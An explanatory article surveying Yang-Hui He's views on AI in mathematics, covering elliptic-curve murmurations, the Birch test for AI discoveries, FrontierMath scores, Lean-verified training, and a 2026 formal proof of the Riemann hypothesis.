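He and colleagues now take S to be all the curves with conductors in some interval and ranks of the same parity, counting curves with identical a_p only once. For conductors between 200 and 400, the average at p = 13 is 0.77 for even ranks and −2.26 for odd ranks. The signs reverse at p = 53, where the averages are −1.48 and 1.51, and reverse again by p = 97, where they are 0.70 and −1.79.

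From Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's work, one would expect the odd-rank curves, most of which have rank 1, to have more solutions and therefore a lower average throughout. The waves are also scale-invariant. If the conductors double, the peaks and crossings move to primes about twice as large, even though the two sets have no curves in common.

People did much of the work, choosing the a_p, grouping the curves and recognizing that the result was strange. They were also lucky, because the database came sorted by conductor and the waves vanish in other orderings. Experts normally rescale a_p to stop it growing with p, which would have made the waves less obvious, but Pozdnyakov didn't know to do that.

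The machine's contribution is harder to identify. He gives more credit to principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The weights in the main direction follow the same wave, even though the method uses no information about ranks. *Murmurations, Mestre--Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves* (2026) also names these directions as the source of the discovery. In both accounts, a person had to see the pattern in the numbers.

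He and colleagues suggest that machine learning would probably have found the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture if the two mathematicians had not. A program trained to predict rank from the a_p learns weights close to those in the conjecture. But the failed attempts with coefficients show that success depends heavily on choosing the a_p, and anyone today would choose them largely because of the conjecture.

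Number theorists took up murmurations quickly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed the pattern on more than a billion curves. Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, proved an exact formula for modular forms, which are closely related to elliptic curves, and pointed out that the original discovery did not explain where the pattern came from. For elliptic curves, Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, considered the prospects for a proof using conductors "grim", so they ordered the curves by the size of their coefficients and conjectured a formula, which nobody has proved yet. Kumar strengthened one of their partial results in November 2026, in a paper written without AI.

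### The Birch test

In autumn 2023, He and other participants in a programme at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge watched a recorded lecture by Birch. The lecture inspired them to propose, half-jokingly, a test for discoveries made by AI. To pass, a discovery must be automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. He has explained these terms differently over the years.

| Criterion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
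|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | no human intervention | no human choice of data, literature or algorithm | no "humans mucking about in the process" |
| Interpretable | precise, and indistinguishable from a human colleague's statement | meaningful to a human expert | concrete enough to state as a conjecture |
| Non-trivial | experts will work on it | significant to the scientific community | hard and interesting enough for experts to work on |

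The 2025 wording of "automatic" is the hardest to satisfy. Read literally, it rules out any discovery that began with a person choosing a database. The change to "non-trivial" also matters, because a result can be significant even if nobody needs to work on it any more.

The Calabi–Yau networks fail on interpretability. So does an experiment by He and Minhyong Kim in which a program learned to tell simple groups from other finite groups by their multiplication tables, with scores of about (0.98, 0.96). In 2021 He used it to propose a "proto-conjecture" that some surface separates the two kinds of table. Such a surface always exists for two such sets of points, so the conjecture has very little content until someone describes the surface. He later admitted that the surface was too complicated and kept changing as he added groups.

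DeepMind's work on knots did produce a precise statement. Researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot from others, then checked which inputs most affected its predictions. This led them to a new relation between the properties. He fails the result on non-triviality because the researchers proved it themselves. It arguably fails on automaticity too, since people chose the properties and worked out the relation after seeing which inputs mattered most.

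The Ramanujan Machine, a program that searches for formulas for famous constants, needs less help. One of its formulas is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))),

which anyone can check numerically. In 2024 He failed its results on non-triviality, because they were either already proved or not influential enough. He said the same of the conservation laws found by AI Feynman, a program that looks for physical laws in data. A year later He listed the Ramanujan Machine among the field's notable successes, which is consistent only if a success need not pass the test.

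Murmurations come closest to passing the Birch test, in He's opinion. They fail on automaticity, as he admits, but he considers them the first conjecture raised with AI's help that is still open and that serious number theorists are working on. He also counts them as interpretable, which gives the machine a little too much credit, because it helped find a pattern in a plot and number theorists then turned that pattern into an exact formula.

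DeepMind's 2025 discovery of unstable singularities in fluid equations also fails on automaticity, because experts steered the search. At such a singularity a solution becomes infinite, but the slightest disturbance can prevent this. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved two of Paul Erdős's problems with no human intervention. Yang-Hui He rates this work automatic, interpretable and almost non-trivial, but Aristotle proposed no conjecture of its own.

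### When a proof counts against a conjecture

The knot result failed the Birch test because its discoverers could prove it. Gauss's guess at the prime number theorem would also have failed if a machine could have proved it quickly for him, even though the guess would have been the same. Better provers therefore make the test harder to pass, and a lack of passes might mean only that people and machines prove the good conjectures too quickly. The 2025 wording avoids this problem by requiring significance, though significance can take decades to judge.

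In November 2026, He wrote that no major conjecture raised by AI had yet passed the Birch test. Later in the same article, he said that the problems AI solved in 2026 were automatic, as interpretable as a theorem can be and "hardly trivial", and that he had yet to ask whether they make Birch happy.

Both statements can be true if the test is only for new conjectures, but then the solutions aren't candidates, since people had posed those problems long before. If they are candidates, the rule He applied to knots should count against them, because the machines left nothing to prove. The solutions also count as automatic only if choosing the problem isn't intervention, and He says that serious mathematicians prompted nearly all of them.

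In 2024 He thought AI was "on the verge of passing the Birch test". He expected machines to generate non-trivial conjectures automatically in the coming years, but warned that selecting the good ones would be the challenge. Some of his colleagues think AI will never be creative enough. He is more neutral, because solving open problems already takes creativity. This is a fair reply to the claim that machines can't be creative, but it doesn't solve the problem of selection, because no program can yet check whether a conjecture is worth working on in the way that Lean can check a proof.

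## Meta-mathematics: language models, and whether the three categories still differ

Mathematicians learn which problems are worth their time partly by reading. Yang-Hui He's third category, meta-mathematics, began with a program trained only on the titles of papers. Word2Vec, one of the simplest language models, turns each word into a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. He and two colleagues applied it to titles from several sections of arXiv, the server where physicists and mathematicians post their preprints. Adding the lists gave identities such as "string-theory + Calabi–Yau = M-theory + G2". This one makes sense in physics because both sides leave the four dimensions of ordinary space and time. String theory has ten dimensions, of which a Calabi–Yau manifold takes up six, and M-theory has eleven, of which a G2 manifold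 takes up seven.

He was more interested in a comparison with viXra, a server for fringe papers. From titles alone, the program could distinguish subfields such as high-energy theory and general relativity on arXiv, but not on viXra. He concluded that the "syntax" of proper science is more self-consistent than that of fringe science. "Syntax" is a loose term here, because Word2Vec mostly ignores word order. A more mundane explanation is that specialists in each subfield share a vocabulary and arXiv's moderators move misfiled papers.

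In 2024 He also gave a good example of what language models couldn't do. ChatGPT could differentiate a function quite accurately, but when asked for the 20th decimal digit of 7/11, it did no better than a one-in-ten guess. The answer is 3, because 7/11 = 0.636363… and every even-numbered digit is a 3. He was therefore not quite right that only long division could settle the question. He also thought that more computing power wouldn't help, and that a model needed to know when to call on mathematical software.

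By 2026, Yang-Hui He had switched to the seventh digit of 23/145, which is 6. This is a better example because the decimals repeat only every 28 digits. He says that a model now hands the division to a program that can do arithmetic. So he was right about the software, but probably wrong about computing power, because a model that writes out its working can do the long division itself in seven lines.

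### What changed in the models

Yang-Hui He credits the improvement to several changes, including that models call outside software and that many agents now work together, with one writing a proof, a second checking it and a third checking the checker. Using several agents helps less if they are copies of one model and miss the same errors, so a proof assistant such as Lean is a valuable addition.

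Lean also changed the training. Developers used to rely on people to mark a chatbot's answers as good or bad. In mathematics, they can reward the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, and He calls Lean the "supreme verifier". He also mentions GRPO, a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its score is

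Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose a model writes eight proofs of a theorem and Lean accepts two. With a reward of 1 for each accepted proof and 0 for the rest, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the accepted proofs score about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones. If Lean rejects all eight, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that theorem. He describes GRPO as a way for a system to grade its own intermediate steps, but in the basic version every step gets the score of the whole attempt.

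In 2025, He worried that there were only millions of lines of Lean, while reliable language models typically needed billions. This kind of training eases that shortage because a model that learns from its own attempts needs far fewer human examples.

The last change is that companies spend more computation on each question, which also works much better with a checker. If a model proves a theorem once in every hundred independent attempts, 300 attempts will produce at least one proof about 95% of the time. Lean can find that proof among the failures, but without it a person might have to read all 300 attempts.

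### Ninety per cent of what?

He measures progress with FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2025 he was one of thirty people whom Epoch AI flew to Berkeley to write the set's hardest level, Tier 4. Models from around April 2025 scored close to zero on Tier 4, according to He. The best score was about 10% by October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 90% by the summer of 2026.

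These scores don't all come from the same test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June update corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. But the corrections can't account for most of the rise. The 2025 model's 10% on the original fifty problems was five correct answers. Even if it also deserved credit for all twelve corrected problems, it would have scored 17 out of 43, or about 40%.

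OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This is a reason for some caution about its own scores, which He puts slightly above 90%, but not about Claude's.

He draws a much broader conclusion from the 90%, that AI can solve "the generic research problem in any branch of mathematics" nine times out of ten, fully automatically, if the problem is well defined. Tier 4 doesn't show this. The problem writers already knew the answers, and a model has to submit only the answer, which He describes as a single exact number of at least about twenty digits. (Epoch AI also allows other mathematical objects.) A model can sometimes find such an answer without a proof. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the first ten billion odd numbers. The first few totals are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so anyone might guess that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² and submit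 10²⁰. The guess is correct, but a mathematician would still want to know why. Tier 4 questions are vastly harder, but a model can still get credit for a correct answer without proving it.

Results on open problems are much lower. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August. Each problem requires a proof or disproof in Lean, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). This score probably understates how well AI would do on research problems in general, because Bloom picked the problems partly for their difficulty and people had already been trying AI on Erdős's problems for months.

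He's own article gives a figure somewhere in between. Epoch AI also keeps a list of 49 open problems from many fields. By autumn 2026, ten had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. The ten were six of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, two of the 18 "solid results", one of the six "major advances" and one of the three "breakthroughs". People helped solve the major advance and the breakthrough, so the problems AI solved alone were all in the lower two categories. Until 16 September, Epoch AI credited joint solutions to humans rather than counting them separately.

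One of the solutions is a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of M₂₃, the only one of the 26 sporadic groups for which nobody had found such a polynomial. The problem suits the format because a computer can check a candidate polynomial. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes how a verifier program tests each proposed solution before a mathematician confirms it. A question such as "what is the right definition here?" would be hard to put on the list.

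A model can nearly always find the answer to a Tier 4 question, though scores were near zero in early 2025. Yang-Hui He's "generic research problem" is different from a Tier 4 question, and by his own count the figure for open problems is 20%.

### Where to put AlphaProof

If language models can now do all three kinds of work, it should be getting harder to say which category a system belongs to. Yang-Hui He has had this trouble himself. In 2024 he put AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry, under meta-mathematics. In 2025 he put its successor, AlphaGeometry2, under bottom-up, saying it had Lean built in. In his 2026 article he corrects this, saying that AlphaProof is built around Lean but the two geometry systems are not, and lists AlphaGeometry2 with the language models again.

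Combining a language model with deduction doesn't require Lean. To prove that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles, AlphaGeometry's language model might suggest marking the midpoint of the base. A separate program then deduces from the rules of geometry that the two halves are congruent, which completes the proof.

AlphaProof appears under both bottom-up and meta-mathematics in He's 2026 slides. Both placements are fair, because a language model writes the proofs in Lean and Lean checks them.

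AlphaEvolve fits all three categories. Mathematicians give it a way of scoring possible solutions, and Google's language model Gemini writes programs that search for good ones. The system keeps the best programs and has Gemini vary them. This search is top-down because it is trial and error on exact data, and it is meta-mathematics because a language model does it. The result can also be bottom-up, since a packing denser than any known before proves that such a density is possible. In a trial on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve mostly rediscovered the best known solutions. Burtsev and colleagues say it improved "several", while He's November article reports progress on 23. He had warned in 2025 that these problems were unusually suitable because their solutions were bounds or numerical counterexamples.

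### The Riemann hypothesis

The most interesting hard case is from 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex values of s where the sum itself makes no sense. Apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function should equal zero only when the real part of s is 1/2. This limits how far the count of primes can stray from a refined version of Gauss's estimate.

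He had classed the Riemann hypothesis as top-down, because Riemann computed the first few zeros by hand and, in He's words, decided "that they looked fine". In 2024 He also suggested how pattern-finding might help to prove it. A new approach might open up if a program could predict better than random guessing whether an integer has an even or odd number of prime factors, which his simple networks had failed to do.

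For the proof, Alpöge instead worked from an analogy with Stepanov's argument for a related theorem, in which polynomials over finite fields replace whole numbers. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including parts outside Alpöge's expertise. The analogy is top-down in He's original sense, which included intuition and experience, but it has little to do with image processing or finding patterns in tables.

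The result was about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, and two tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one already stated in Mathlib. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false one.

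Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Claude to run the checks on all 175,187 files (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Using Claude this way isn't circular, because the verdict comes from the checking programs and other people got the same one.

Only weeks earlier, He had used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a statement whose Lean proof was still `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.

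### One enterprise, with parts missing

Yang-Hui He thinks that meta-mathematics has "swallowed" the other two categories and that all three are now "a single enterprise". The language model supplies the "vibe", his word for the gut feeling that something is true. Experiments use exact data, and Lean verifies the result.

The Riemann proof fits this description fairly well, except that nobody needed a new dataset for its main idea. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which some mathematicians call the "Mathpocalypse", fits it much less well. The company published 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. Yang-Hui He says that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. OpenAI hadn't formalized all the results in Lean or checked all the papers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann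 Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that in mid-November many of the results had still not gone through the tests that Kevin Buzzard recommends for AI-written Lean proofs.

If nobody has formalized a paper, a language model can still be applied to it, but there is no formal check of its correctness. The paper may still be right, and an expert can check it in the traditional way, but doing this for 722 papers would take a long time.

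Formalizing a result doesn't always verify its written proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so the bottom-up and meta-mathematical parts of this result still differ. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately.

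He is right that the tools have merged, since the same model can search the literature, look for patterns and write a formal proof. But the reasons for believing its output remain distinct. A mathematician reading one of the October papers needs to know whether Lean has checked the argument, whether the evidence is only numerical, or whether a model has just written something that sounds right.

The four phases in the *Nature* comment that He co-wrote in June avoid the difficulty of classifying software. They also separate setting the agenda from proposing conjectures, whereas He's top-down category combines the two. The distinction matters because, as Burtsev and colleagues point out, most AI-generated conjectures are trivial, already known or false, and experts have to decide which to pursue. They suggest that a system could first map existing mathematics to find gaps and then make conjectures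 to fill them.

However, the scheme puts solving and verifying in one phase. This made sense in June, when solutions were scarce, but the October release has many proposed solutions and too little verification. Yang-Hui He's older categories describe this situation better, because they separate what a language model has written from what Lean has checked.

### What is left for people

In June, Burtsev, He and their colleagues wrote that people still made "the decisive creative leaps". The Riemann proof makes that claim harder to defend. Alpöge chose the analogy, but at least some of what Claude added seems more than routine.

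In November, He made the narrower claim that a human must still decide what is worth asking. He points out that the most striking results of the summer all began with mathematicians who cared about the question. This is good evidence about how people have used AI so far, but weaker evidence about what AI could do if someone told it to choose its own questions. He doesn't rule out that AI could choose them.

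He has also considered what would be left for mathematicians if machines did everything. In 2025 He expected them to become "priests to oracles", interpreting machine proofs for everyone else, much as philosophers have spent centuries interpreting Plato. He called this a distant future then, but now says it doesn't seem so far away. He told Scientific American that people will remain indispensable for "interpretation, context and evaluation", and compared mathematics to the music of Bach, which he didn't compose but can listen to all day. The comparison with priests seems more apt, because people can enjoy a Bach cantata without an explanation, whereas someone would have to find the ideas in 17 million lines of Lean before anyone could enjoy them.

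He ended the 2025 article with a remark he thought a number of his colleagues would agree with: "I don't care whether it is God, AI, or Terry Tao" who proves the Riemann hypothesis, "I just want to know." His colleagues now know that the hypothesis is true, but most of them presumably also wanted to know why.

According to He, Tao is among the most influential supporters of AI in mathematics but has become more troubled. Since the October release, He has shown audiences a slide that puts David Hilbert's 1930 motto, "we must know, we will know", next to Tao's "We have to slow down." Mathematicians have also formed several alliances to align AI with their community's values. He supposes they were bothered most that a private company, with no obligation to academic rigour, published papers it hadn't fully checked. He also says, with some regret, that AI companies came to mathematics to sell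 a product whose selling point is verifiability, not out of interest in the subject.

Shing-Tung Yau, the geometer whose theorem put his name on Calabi–Yau manifolds, is more relaxed. In *丘成桐：AI时代，中国数学的黄金时代*, an interview with Xiao and Bai (2026), Yau encourages young people to let AI solve a problem first and to understand the solution later. Yau still wants them to understand it, because only then can they ask the next, deeper question. Understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take a while, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge released only the code.
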